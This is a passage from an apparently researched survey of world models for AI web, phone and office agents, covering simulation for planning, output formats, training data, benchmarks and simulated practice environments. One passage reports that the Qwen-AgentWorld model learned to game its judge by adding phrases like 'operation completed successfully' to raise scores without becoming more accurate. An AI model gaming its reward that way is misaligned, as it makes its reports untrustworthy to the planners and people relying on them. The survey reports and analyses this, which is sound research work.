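On WebArena's 812 tasks, simulation raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Tree search on the real site reached 19.2% with GPT-4o, but took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for simulation. These results are now out of date, and they were not high even at the time. SteP, an agent that uses procedures written by people, had already scored 35.8% with GPT-4. The gain from simulation varied by site. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on map tasks but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suspect that a shop can show too many different product lists for the model to learn.

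On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks from 137 websites, adding the world model to an existing GPT-3.5 Turbo agent raised the share of tasks with every step correct from 15.3% to 25.4% for new tasks on sites the model had seen before, from 6.2% to 8.5% on unfamiliar sites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% on unfamiliar kinds of site. The paper describes this as strong generalization, but most of the gain was on familiar sites.

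The most useful result for choosing a form comes from a smaller test on 200 WebArena tasks:

| What the evaluator saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The action, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| A predicted description of the change | 22.0% |
| A predicted full page | 14.5% |

The full page is the more complete prediction, yet it left the agent worse off than no prediction at all.

Short descriptions can also be incomplete, wrong or vague. Chae and colleagues found that the model's predictions covered 43% of the true description, compared with 34% for GPT-4o without training. They also sorted 50 faulty predictions by hand. Of these, 42% included things that didn't exist, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a control works, for example predicting good search results after the agent had typed a new query without deleting the old one. A further 24% were true but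 too vague to help, like "a comprehensive layout" of "order-related functionalities".

### Why a picture can look right and be wrong

A predicted screenshot could show where the checkout button is and which of two similar icons is lit, while a sentence saying that the cart holds one item gives neither detail. Most image generators used for this are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

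That process suits photographs better than text. A shoe still looks like a shoe if its edge is two pixels off, but a few wrong pixels can turn $36 into $86 or make it unreadable. Small print also covers so little of the screen that errors in it hardly affect the average error over the whole image. A language model always produces legible text because it picks characters and words from a fixed list, though it can still pick the wrong digit.

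*ViMo* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the next screen's image and text separately. It finds the text on the current screen and covers it with white boxes. A diffusion model predicts the next screen, including the boxes, and GPT-4o then generates the text for each box. Text on keyboards and clock faces stays in the image because it rarely changes and is hard to place.

After the click on "Add to cart", the diffusion model would only have to draw a box beside the cart icon, and GPT-4o would write the "1" in it. If the diffusion model left out the box for the confirmation message, GPT-4o would have nowhere to write the message.

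Human raters judged that 91% of ViMo's screens followed from the user's action, compared with 59% for the best of three other systems, a diffusion model that also drew the text. ViMo was slow, however. Luo and colleagues report 8 seconds for the picture and 30 for the text, and a later count that includes the other steps comes to 160 seconds per screen.

A second kind of error is missing a small but important change on the screen. A badge that changes from 0 to 1 might occupy 1,600 of a phone screen's 2.6 million pixels. If the world model returns the current screen as its prediction, 99.9% of the pixels are right, but the prediction is useless because it leaves out the change.

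Koh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, found that image generators did something close to this. They tested models on six sets of recorded phone actions, and measured both how similar the predicted screen was to the real one and how often three AI judges agreed that it followed from the action. gWorld, their own model, writes code:

| Model | Output | Similarity | Follows from the action |
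|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit, 20B | Image | 65.2% | 13.4% |
| Emu3.5, 34B | Image | 70.5% | 25.8% |
| gWorld, 8B | Code | 70.3% | 74.9% |
| gWorld, 32B | Code | 71.4% | 79.6% |

Emu3.5 scored as well as the smaller gWorld model on similarity alone. But its score depended almost entirely on how much the real screen had changed (a correlation of 0.92), as one would expect if its output stayed close to its input.

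The case against image generators is weaker for the best commercial ones than for the open ones in the table. On a related test, judges gave Gemini 3 Pro Image 92.6% for following the action. GPT-Image-2 scored 91.7% on a set of Chinese phone apps, and it reproduced the elements on the page better than any of the code-only models tested there.

### Code that draws the next screen

Since a web page is code, a world model can write the next page in HTML and have a browser draw it. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Code2World*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this for phone screens. To predict the result of clicking "Add to cart", it would write out the whole product page again, with a 1 in the cart badge and the message in place. The text is sharp, and the buttons are real HTML elements with exact positions.

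Photographs are the main thing missing from Code2World's predictions, which replace each one with a label such as "[IMG: Red Shoe]". An evaluator can still identify the shoe from the label, but it couldn't answer WebDreamer's question about which birds are on a shirt.

A model that predicts the next screen as code can make the same mistake as one that predicts pictures: the screen looks realistic but doesn't show the effect of the action. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded their model only for resembling the real next screen, its score for placing page elements rose from 58.7 to 65.4 out of 100, but its score for following the action hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.9. When they rewarded it only for following the action, that score rose to 88.2. The full model, trained with both rewards, reached 94.3.

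gWorld works much like Code2World, except that it first writes a short explanation of what the action will change and then the code. One risk of this approach is that broken code produces no screen at all. Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that Koh, Han and colleagues started from, failed in this way 40% of the time, and training cut the rate to 1.4%. Photographs turned out to matter less than one might expect. They dominated only 17% of the test screens, and on those the larger gWorld was about five points less accurate.

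Koh, Han and colleagues estimate that the small model takes 0.55 seconds to predict one screen and the large one 1.3 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for ViMo. They calculated this from the total output of four powerful chips, probably working on many screens at once, so a single user would wait longer.

A model that writes every page from scratch may draw the same shop differently on each visit, or show a page that the app doesn't have. *AppDeltaWorld* (Xu, Feng et al., 2026) addresses this with a memory of each app's screens and the actions that connect them. When the agent taps, the system works out which known type of screen the agent is on. It then looks up which types of screen have followed a tap in the same area and retrieves a page skeleton from one of them. A language model fills in the skeleton, an image generator supplies the photographs, and a browser draws the result. If the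 memory has no record of such a tap leading anywhere, the system can reject the action as invalid.

The model writes a complete page, not just the changes. Its output averages 8,309 tokens, more than that of any other code model in the same test. The paper calls this output "delta code", where "delta" means the difference from the skeleton.

On 500 screens from Chinese apps, AppDeltaWorld had the best overall fidelity score, 73.5 against 72.3 for GPT-Image-2. It was well ahead on page elements and layout but behind on following the action, with 79.7 against 91.7. Without the skeletons retrieved from memory, AppDeltaWorld's action score dropped to 65.2, so the memory helps, but only with apps whose screens are already in it.

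### Which form helps an agent most

These systems are hard to compare because they use different data and underlying models. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) compares four kinds of world model trained on the same phone data. One describes only the change, one describes the whole next screen, one writes code, and one generates an image. The first three started from the same family of Qwen language models, but the image model had to start from an image generator.

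They first measured fidelity. AI judges rated the text predictions for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and descriptions of the change earned 12.5 points out of 15, compared with 8.1 for descriptions of the whole screen. The two visual forms had a separate test, scored out of 100:

| Measure | Code | Diffusion image |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the action | 96.5 | 79.2 |
| Page elements match | 79.1 | 32.2 |
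| Layout holds together | 81.4 | 34.1 |
| Overall visual similarity (SigLIP) | 87.1 | 82.2 |

The last row again makes the image look much better than it is.

The next experiment tested whether the predictions helped agents choose single actions in recorded sessions. Each agent proposed three actions, and the world model predicted the result of each. With GPT-5.4, the share of correct steps rose from 70.4% without the world model to 74.7% with predictions written as code, close to the 75.2% possible if the agent had always chosen the best of its three actions. Descriptions of the whole screen gave 72.2%, images 70.5%, and descriptions of the change 69.5%, slightly worse than no world model.

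The paper's biggest gain is less believable. Code predictions raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 46.4% to 71.6%, exactly the score that perfect choices would give. The two scores also match to the second decimal in all three parts of the test. An error in the table seems more likely than an evaluator that never chose wrong.

The order changed when the agents had to complete whole tasks. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in working Android apps, which the world models had not seen in training. The image generator was too slow to include. These are success rates in per cent:

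| Agent's language model | No world model | Change only | Whole screen in words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |

Predicting a description of the change worked better than predicting code with all four models. With Gemini 3 Flash, a task used about 57,000 tokens with descriptions and 217,000 with code, and the running time rose from 16 minutes to 45. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that code did worst on tasks that involved typing or editing text, where the rendered page could miss a small change and mislead the evaluator.

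Predicting pages as code gave excellent fidelity on familiar apps, but on unfamiliar ones it helped three of the four agents the least. One plausible reason is that a code model has to specify every detail of a page, including those it can only guess, while a sentence describing the page can leave those out.

The agents with a world model also use Gemini 3 Flash to choose among three actions. The plain agents in the first column don't, so part of the gain over them may come from Gemini's choice. This doesn't affect the comparison between forms of prediction. Adding a world model also doesn't always help. In a different agent framework that already did more checking of its own work, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 57.2% of the tasks alone and between 51% and 55% with any of the three world models.

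### Predicting a vector

Writing or drawing the whole next screen is unnecessary if the evaluator needs only a few facts about it. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026), Yu, Choi and colleagues instead train a model to predict a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the next screen. A neural network turns the real next screenshot into such a vector, and the model learns to match it.

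Copying is a danger here too, because the vectors for a page with an empty cart and one with a single item will be very close. The researchers therefore use contrastive training, which pulls the prediction towards the right answer and pushes it away from wrong ones. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(ẑ·n/τ) ) ]

where ẑ is the predicted vector and z⁺ is the vector of the real next screen. The sum runs over the wrong answers n, which include the current screen and screens from unrelated steps. All vectors have length 1, so the product of two of them measures how similar they are, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close calls. In the disk task, a prediction that stays at "cart: 0" now incurs a penalty, however much that page resembles the right one.

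The same model also learns to score the agent's candidate actions. After training, Yu and colleagues remove the part that predicts the next screen, so the model only scores actions while the agent is running, which makes it fast. In a test on recorded steps with Qwen3-VL-8B, it added about 0.1 seconds to a step that took 4.7 seconds without it, whereas Code2World added 10 seconds and a diffusion model added 167. On AndroidWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 27.7% to 40.2% with the model, compared with 28.6% with Code2World and 33.9% with the diffusion model.

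Most of that improvement came from training the model to score actions, which brought the agent to 36.4% without any training in prediction. Adding next-vector prediction raised this to 38.2%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 40.2%, a gain of two or three tasks out of about 110 at each step.

The result also hardly fits the definition of a world model as M(sₜ, aₜ). The model reads all the candidate actions together and learns to predict only where the correct one leads, so a planner cannot use it to predict what would happen after a different click. It also provides no prediction for a developer or a safety check to use.

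## How the world models are trained

A world model learns from examples that each contain a state, an action and the state that followed. Chae and colleagues used about 14,000 examples from WebArena's test sites, but covering the wider web takes many more, from many more sites. An easy way to collect them is to let a program click at random.

### Dreamer-7B and random clicking

Gu and colleagues used this method to train Dreamer-7B, the small model that can replace GPT-4o in WebDreamer. Their program started from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and clicked, hovered, typed or picked menu options. They made clicks more likely than other actions, as clicks are for people. They also gave priority to elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a newly opened menu, so that the data would include actions that depend on previous ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied sensible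 queries for search boxes.

The program took a screenshot before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, described in words what had changed between the two. The researchers then removed failed actions, pages that had blocked the program, and harmful content. This left 3.16 million examples from 1.25 million web addresses, and 84% of the examples were clicks.

Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained to predict the effect of an action on a web page. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the training descriptions from screenshots taken before and after each action, and Dreamer-7B learned to write the same descriptions from the first screenshot and the action alone. The larger model's task was easier because it could see the change, which probably explains how Dreamer-7B came to outperform it as a world model. WebDreamer completed 24.0% of the Mind2Web-Live tasks with Dreamer-7B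 and 18.3% with Qwen2-VL-72B. With Qwen2-VL-7B before this training, it completed 19.2%, slightly less than an agent that didn't simulate at all.

Gu and colleagues chose between versions of the model during training by testing whether each version's predictions led the evaluator to score the right action at least as high as the wrong ones. Dreamer-7B passed this test in 83.0% of 141 situations and GPT-4o in 80.9%. The test is coarse because a tie counts as a pass and the evaluator can give only three scores. The untrained 7B model matched GPT-4o's result, although it was much less useful for planning.

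More training data generally improved success, but the gains were uneven. On Mind2Web-Live, success rose steadily with the number of examples and then began to level off. On Online-Mind2Web, it dipped slightly at first and then kept rising. Training a separate model for each of VisualWebArena's three sites, with 25,000 extra examples per site, raised success from 21.4% to 25.0% on the classifieds site and from 25.4% to 26.3% on the shopping site. Success stayed at 15.9% on the Reddit-like forum, where pages are long and full of text. Across the three sites, the gain was three tasks out of 233. The paper says the specialized models surpass GPT-4o, but their overall score of 23.2% equals GPT-4o's in that comparison.

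### WebWorld's larger mixture

Random clicks rarely add up to anything a user would want to do. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, therefore combined them with two more purposeful ways of collecting data:

| Method | Sessions | What happens in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawling | 293,511 | A program takes 3 to 10 random actions on a site |
| Free exploration | 38,356 | An agent sets its own goals, for up to 30 steps |
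| Set tasks | 94,001 | An agent carries out a generated task |

The three methods produced about 426,000 trajectories, meaning recorded sequences of states and actions. Over half of the full dataset's 1.06 million items are chats, question-and-answer pairs and similar text, which the paper's breakdown marks as not coming from real websites. The paper therefore overstates when it describes the dataset as more than a million real-world trajectories.

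Dreamer-7B predicts the effect of one action in a few sentences, whereas WebWorld uses the session so far to generate the entire next page, usually as an accessibility tree. This makes WebWorld slower, but an agent can keep acting on the predicted pages for 30 steps or more.

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of WebWorld with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3 models. After the main training, they added 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about the action before predicting its result. Using 10,000 worked no better. To test the models, they had GPT-4o judge whether each predicted page showed the main effect of the action. Training raised the 8B model's score from 26.9% to 70.1%. The 32B version reached 71.0%, about the same as two strong 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1 (71.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (70.3%). WebWorld had an advantage because the test pages came from the same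 collection process as its training data.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld's predictions are too optimistic and tend to show the agent's action succeeding. Their data selection may be partly responsible. They removed every action that left the page unchanged, because the usual cause was slow loading, and they kept only the successful sessions from the set tasks. The resulting training data contains few examples of buttons that do nothing or attempts that end badly. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) instead keeps failed runs because they show how a poor action leads to a bad result. Planning requires such examples, since much of it consists of rejecting poor actions.

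### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team, which worked on WebWorld with Zhejiang University, published *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a single world model for seven types of environment: websites, Android apps, desktop programs, command-line terminals, software projects, web search, and tools that an agent calls directly. The model comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Both work only with text, so a screen is represented as a list of its elements.

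The team collected more than 10 million trajectories by running agents on its own servers and virtual machines, gathering public records such as terminal sessions and tool logs, and reusing trajectories from the development of earlier Qwen models. Training then took place in three stages.

**Continued pre-training.** The model learned to predict the environment's responses word by word, and also read specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. A simulated hospital system, for example, has to contain plausible medical records. Many responses teach nothing, because a tool merely repeats its input. To find these, Zuo and colleagues compared the set of words in the action, A, with the set in the response, B:

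overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A|  novelty = |B \ A| / |B|

The model learned from only 5% of the text in responses that echoed the agent's action, but from all of the text in responses that mostly contained new information, such as the contents of a file. A response counted as an echo if it had at least 70% overlap and under 30% novelty. Overlap is the share of the action's words that reappear in the response, and novelty is the share of the response's words that are not in the action. For example, if an agent sends "save note free delivery" and the tool answers "note free delivery", the overlap is 75% and the novelty is zero, so the response is an echo.

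Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to reason about an action before predicting its result. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples. A judge picked the best attempt for each, and the team discarded those that were still too weak, leaving 7,094.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model made predictions and was rewarded for their fidelity. A language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, for a total of 5 to 25. Some examples also had a small program that checked the prediction and awarded either 0 or 25. The team combined judge and program in a ratio of 9 to 1.

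That ratio seems to be a weighting, in which case the program has little influence on the combined reward. For example, a judge might give 20 points to a well-formatted page that shows two disks in the cart instead of one. The combined reward is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 if the program catches the mistake, and 20.5 if the page passes.

The judge was also open to manipulation. The model began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. This habit would be harmful in a planner, because the evaluator would read that every action had worked. Besides using the checking programs, Zuo and colleagues responded by having the judge compare predictable content, such as the text of a file, word for word with the real result. They also tried rewarding predictions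 that a judge rated as able to pass for real, but the model hardly improved.

They tested the result on AgentWorldBench, a new benchmark of 2,170 steps recorded while five strong agents worked on nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with what really happened and scored it on the same five qualities, scaled to 100. Some of the results:

| Model | Websites | Desktop | Tool calls | Web search | All seven types |
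|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 51.0 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (its starting point) | 48.6 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 30.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 49.6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B (its starting point) | 47.1 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 56.6 |

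The larger Qwen-AgentWorld came first overall, by less than half a point. It came sixth on websites, and fifth on websites, apps and desktop programs together. Its lead over general models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it had been trained on the qualities that the benchmark scores and the others had not. The 35B model's gain is more impressive, because training brought a fairly small model close to the best general models of the time.

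In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning to terminal data only. Scores also rose in other areas, by 11.5 points for software projects, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for tool calls. The researchers conclude that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond. But the improvement appeared within the first ten training steps, which would also fit the simpler explanation that the model quickly learned what kind of answer the judge prefers.

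### Practice in a simulated environment

Besides using these models for lookahead, an agent can train inside one, much as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's controller trained inside a predicted video game. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next page, and the agent continues from there. No real site is involved, so mistakes do no harm, and the agent doesn't need the world model after training.

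*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a world model to improve an agent after its self-training had reached a plateau. The agent, based on Llama 3.3 70B, attempted 1,516 tasks on real websites and then trained on its own successes. The first round raised its success rate on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites, from 33.0% to 38.7%, but two more rounds brought no further improvement. *WebEvolver* also trained a world model on the recordings from the real websites. The agent used this model to practise tasks it had failed, taking up to seven steps in each. Adding the successful practice runs to its training data raised its success rate to 42.5%, compared with 39.0% when using invented runs made without a world model.

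The world model learned from two rounds of the agent's recordings, and the agent then learned from the world model. Fang and colleagues call this co-evolution, although the improved agent did not collect new data for the world model. GPT-4o rated the overall quality of the world model's predictions at 73% for the first step and 45% for the third. The researchers argue that invented pages do little harm in training, because the agent is learning how to act and not what a particular page contains. The result partly supports this, but the same errors would matter more in lookahead planning. Fang and colleagues also used the world model for lookahead, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, and the success rate rose to 51.4% when planning two steps ahead.

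WebWorld produced larger gains as a source of training data than as a tool for lookahead. Xiao and colleagues used it to generate 8,000 successful practice runs, then trained small agents on them. The 8B agent improved from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena and from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises on simple pages. Lookahead with WebWorld raised a GPT-4o agent's MiniWoB++ score by only 1.2 points, or 3.2 with GPT-5 as the evaluator. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for making training data. However, their small agents had far more room to improve than GPT-4o, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

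Zuo and colleagues found that practising in a simulator helps an agent only if the simulator is good enough. They used 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles jobs such as sorting email and managing files. With Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator, the agent's score on one test of these jobs rose from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, it was 47.8. In simulated tool use, the agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, at first fell from 32.4% to 31.5%, even with Qwen-AgentWorld. It rose to 36.1% once the researchers gave the simulator the contents of the hidden databases and instructions on when to return an error or an incomplete result.

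They used a similar method for web search, training the agent in invented worlds so that it couldn't answer from memory. The simulator left complete answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find them. After this training it scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the real web, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine. The agent trained in simulation opened more pages as training went on, while the other opened fewer, because real search results often contained the answer. The advantage may therefore come more from the harder exercises than from simulation itself, though a simulator makes those exercises easy to set up.

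### Building the environment instead

A world model's predictions can be inconsistent, for example showing a disk in the cart on one page and an empty cart on the next. *Agent World Model* (2026) avoids this problem by using language models to write environments as software, in which a database holds the state and code determines the result of each action.

Its successor, WildAWM, creates whole personal computers (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *Agent World Model in the Wild*, October 2026). A coding agent running on GLM-5.2, an open model, invents a person and plans that person's days one at a time. For each day, it writes a program that adds the resulting messages, files and database records. The system keeps the result only if two separate runs of the program produce the same state. The agent being trained can use 15 copied websites, a set of software tools and the command line.

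In one task, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for a rack of equipment. The agent must find the approval in a chat, compare specifications from three files, and add the best protector to the cart in a copy of the Amazon store. Two of the protectors have identical specifications, so the agent must check the product photos to see which has the white body and digital display. Then it writes a note and messages a colleague. Short programs check the final state of the computer.

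There are only 341 tasks because most of the effort went into making sure they worked. Each had to be possible but not too easy, and the checking programs had to agree with two AI judges on six attempts. When Wang and colleagues trained a small agent on data produced without the agreement check, it averaged 22.6% on four tests, barely above its 22.3% before training. With all the checks, it averaged 31.9%.

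The main experiment trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only on WildAWM's tasks and tested it elsewhere:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| WebArena | 53.5 | 67.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.2 | 49.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Average of all eight tests | 42.8 | 53.4 |

This is the clearest evidence that skills from an artificial environment carry over to real tasks, since Online-Mind2Web runs on live websites and the agent improved on all eight tests. Part of the gain came from 100 recordings of GLM-5.2 performing tasks, which the agent learned from before its own practice began. Without them, its average rose about half as much, to 48.1. A much smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters, gained almost nothing on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, where its score went from 0.9 to 1.0.

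World models are still useful alongside runnable environments because they can at least try to simulate an environment that nobody has programmed. Someone has to build each runnable environment, and no coding agent can rebuild a search engine and the web behind it.

### Prediction as a warm-up for the agent

An agent might also benefit from learning to predict, even if it never uses a separate world model. To test this, Zuo and colleagues took a 35B Qwen model and trained it with reinforcement learning to predict single next states. It called no tools and completed no tasks during this training. They then used the same model as an agent:

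| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (facts found, F1) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (assistant work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (assistant work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

One command-line task shows how the training can help. The agent has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejects the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, added the address to the list of known recipients, and solved the task. On Terminal-Bench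 as a whole, the share of correct predictions in the model's written reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

The improvement is large and consistent, but its cause is less certain because Zuo and colleagues compare the model with an earlier version, not with one that had received as much reinforcement learning on another reasoning task. Also, none of the seven tests consists mainly of clicking through websites. Related work still suggests that learning to predict outcomes helps agents. Zuo and colleagues cite ECHO, a method that trains an agent to predict terminal output while it learns to act, and that roughly doubled success on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes PaW, which also adds next-state prediction to an agent's training.

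### Purchases and other actions missing from the data

Researchers take care that programs clicking at random on real websites don't buy anything. Two of WebWorld's instructions for exploring agents forbid payments, and a third also forbids submitting forms, posting, deleting, registering and logging in. The agents that collected data for *Explorer* (2025) stopped whenever a site asked for a login or a payment, so they completed no bookings or transactions. *InSTA* (2025), which generates tasks for agents across the web, tells its task writer to avoid purchases, comments and new accounts.

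Even recordings of real customers may not show whether a payment went through. *OPeRA* (2025) logged people's shopping on Amazon through a browser extension, but left out the checkout details to protect their privacy. It counts a click on a button such as "Buy now" as a purchase.

As a result, web world models are probably least reliable for the actions that matter most, though none of these projects measured this. A model's training data may include thousands of clicks that open product pages but hardly any real orders that go through or fail, so it has to predict the result of "Place order" from general knowledge in its original training text. A tendency to predict success makes this worse, because the planner needs predictions of problems such as a declined card or a duplicate order. A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model predicts such actions well if the test also includes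 few of them, as WebWorld's probably does.

Deletions are a problem mainly on services that the researchers don't control. On their own virtual machines, researchers can let an agent delete a folder, record the result and restore the machine. They can do the same for shopping if the shop is a copy. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent uses screenshots to rebuild real sites as working programs that researchers can reset, so an agent could place any number of orders there. But a screenshot doesn't show how the real shop handles a declined card or a second click on the order button. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that simulations only approximate processes such as payment, and that agents trained in them may struggle on the live system even when the two look identical.

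## World models for office programs, tool calls and code

A copilot changes things that its user already owns. Its edits stay in a document after the program closes, and its tool calls alter records that may not appear on any screen. The response to an action often leaves out the part that matters most:

| Action | What comes back | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a column from a budget in Excel | The sheet without the column | Whether formulas on other sheets depended on it |
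| Call an order system's "create order" tool | A timeout message | Whether the order exists |
| Change a line in a shop's delivery-charge code | "File updated" | Whether the total at checkout is now right |

A world model could predict the middle column perfectly and still not help the agent with the last column. In 2026, researchers published world models for office programs, tool calls and code. The models differ mainly in what they predict.

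### The Computer-Using World Model

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Guan, Yu and colleagues argue that office software is largely deterministic but still poorly suited to trial and error, because actions are slow, undo is limited, and a single mistake can corrupt a document.

Their model works in two stages. Suppose a user wants to protect an Excel workbook with a password, and one candidate action is to click "Protect Workbook". A language model that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes the screenshot and the action and describes what will change, for example that a menu opens under the button. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, then draws the next screenshot from the current one and the description:

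Δₜ = f_text(sₜ, aₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ = f_image(sₜ, Δₜ)

Here Δₜ is the description and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted screen. Most clicks in an office program change only a small part of the window, so the image editor can leave the rest unchanged.

The training data came from GUI-360, a collection of recordings of agents using Office. Guan and colleagues used 2,876 steps for training and 339 for testing, far fewer than the 3.16 million examples used to train Dreamer-7B. As with Dreamer-7B, the language model learned to predict descriptions written by another model, in this case GPT-5. The image editor learned to draw the screenshot taken after the action.

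The researchers kept only successful sessions and removed steps that left the screen unchanged. The model's training data, like WebWorld's, therefore included few failed actions. It also included no actions whose entire effect was off screen, which can be the most dangerous ones in a large workbook.

A round of reinforcement learning then improved the descriptions. The reward was

R = R_judge − R_len

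where R_judge is GPT-5's score for accuracy, from 0 to 1, and R_len is a penalty for descriptions much longer or shorter than the reference. Lengths between 75% and 125% of the reference cost nothing. If the reference has 100 tokens and the model writes 150, the excess over 125 is 25 tokens, and the penalty is 25/125 = 0.2. The penalty discourages padding, which tends to add changes that never happen.

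### How accurate the Office predictions are

GPT-5 scored the descriptions on eight aspects, including the toolbar, the side panels and the main editing area. The untrained model scored 0.60, the trained one 0.68, and the one with reinforcement learning 0.69.

These scores are generous. If neither the prediction nor the reference mentions a side panel, the prediction gets full marks for side panels. The main editing area, which holds the user's work, counts for 1.5 of the total weight of 8, so a description that is wrong about the document but right about everything else would score 6.5/8, or 0.81.

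A second measure is closer to what a planner needs. Guan and colleagues had an agent choose its next action once from the real screen and once from the predicted description alone, then scored how well the two choices agreed. Training raised agreement from 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.39 to 0.47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reinforcement learning accounted for a good part of these gains, even though it had barely changed GPT-5's score.

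For the pictures, a program read the text on the predicted and real screens and compared the meanings. The table also gives structural similarity, a standard image measure where 1 means the images are identical.

| Source of the description | Image editor | Text match | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the action | Untrained | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Untrained language model | Untrained | 0.60 | 0.53 |
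| Trained language model | Untrained | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Trained language model | Trained | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Giving the image editor any description improved text legibility the most. This supports the two-stage design, since even an untrained language model predicts the effect of a click better than the image editor does.

### Choosing among five Office actions

To test whether the predictions help, Guan and colleagues had an agent propose five actions for each of the 339 test steps. The world model predicted the result of each, and the agent picked one. The scores show how often it picked the action in the recording, in per cent:

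| Agent's language model | No world model | Description | Picture | Picture and description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

Pictures helped all four agents, but each got just two to ten more steps right out of 339. The paper reports relative increases of 4% for GPT-4o and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It also calls the scores task completion rates, although the agents only chose a single action at each step and did not carry out whole tasks. An action counted as wrong if it differed from the recorded one, even if it would have worked equally well.

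The proposer limited the results more than the world model did. In 34% to 47% of the steps, depending on the agent, the recorded action wasn't among the five candidates. With perfect predictions, Qwen3-VL-8B could have reached only 53%.

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse when given both the picture and the description than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two may contradict each other, or that independent errors in each may add up. The second explanation is doubtful because the image editor draws the picture from the description, so the picture will usually repeat the description's mistakes.

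The experiment also does not compare prediction with the obvious alternative in an office program, copying the file and trying the action on the copy. Koh and colleagues had named Excel as a program where real search is easy because files can be copied. Trying the action would be slower than predicting its result, but it would show the true result, including a broken formula on another sheet.

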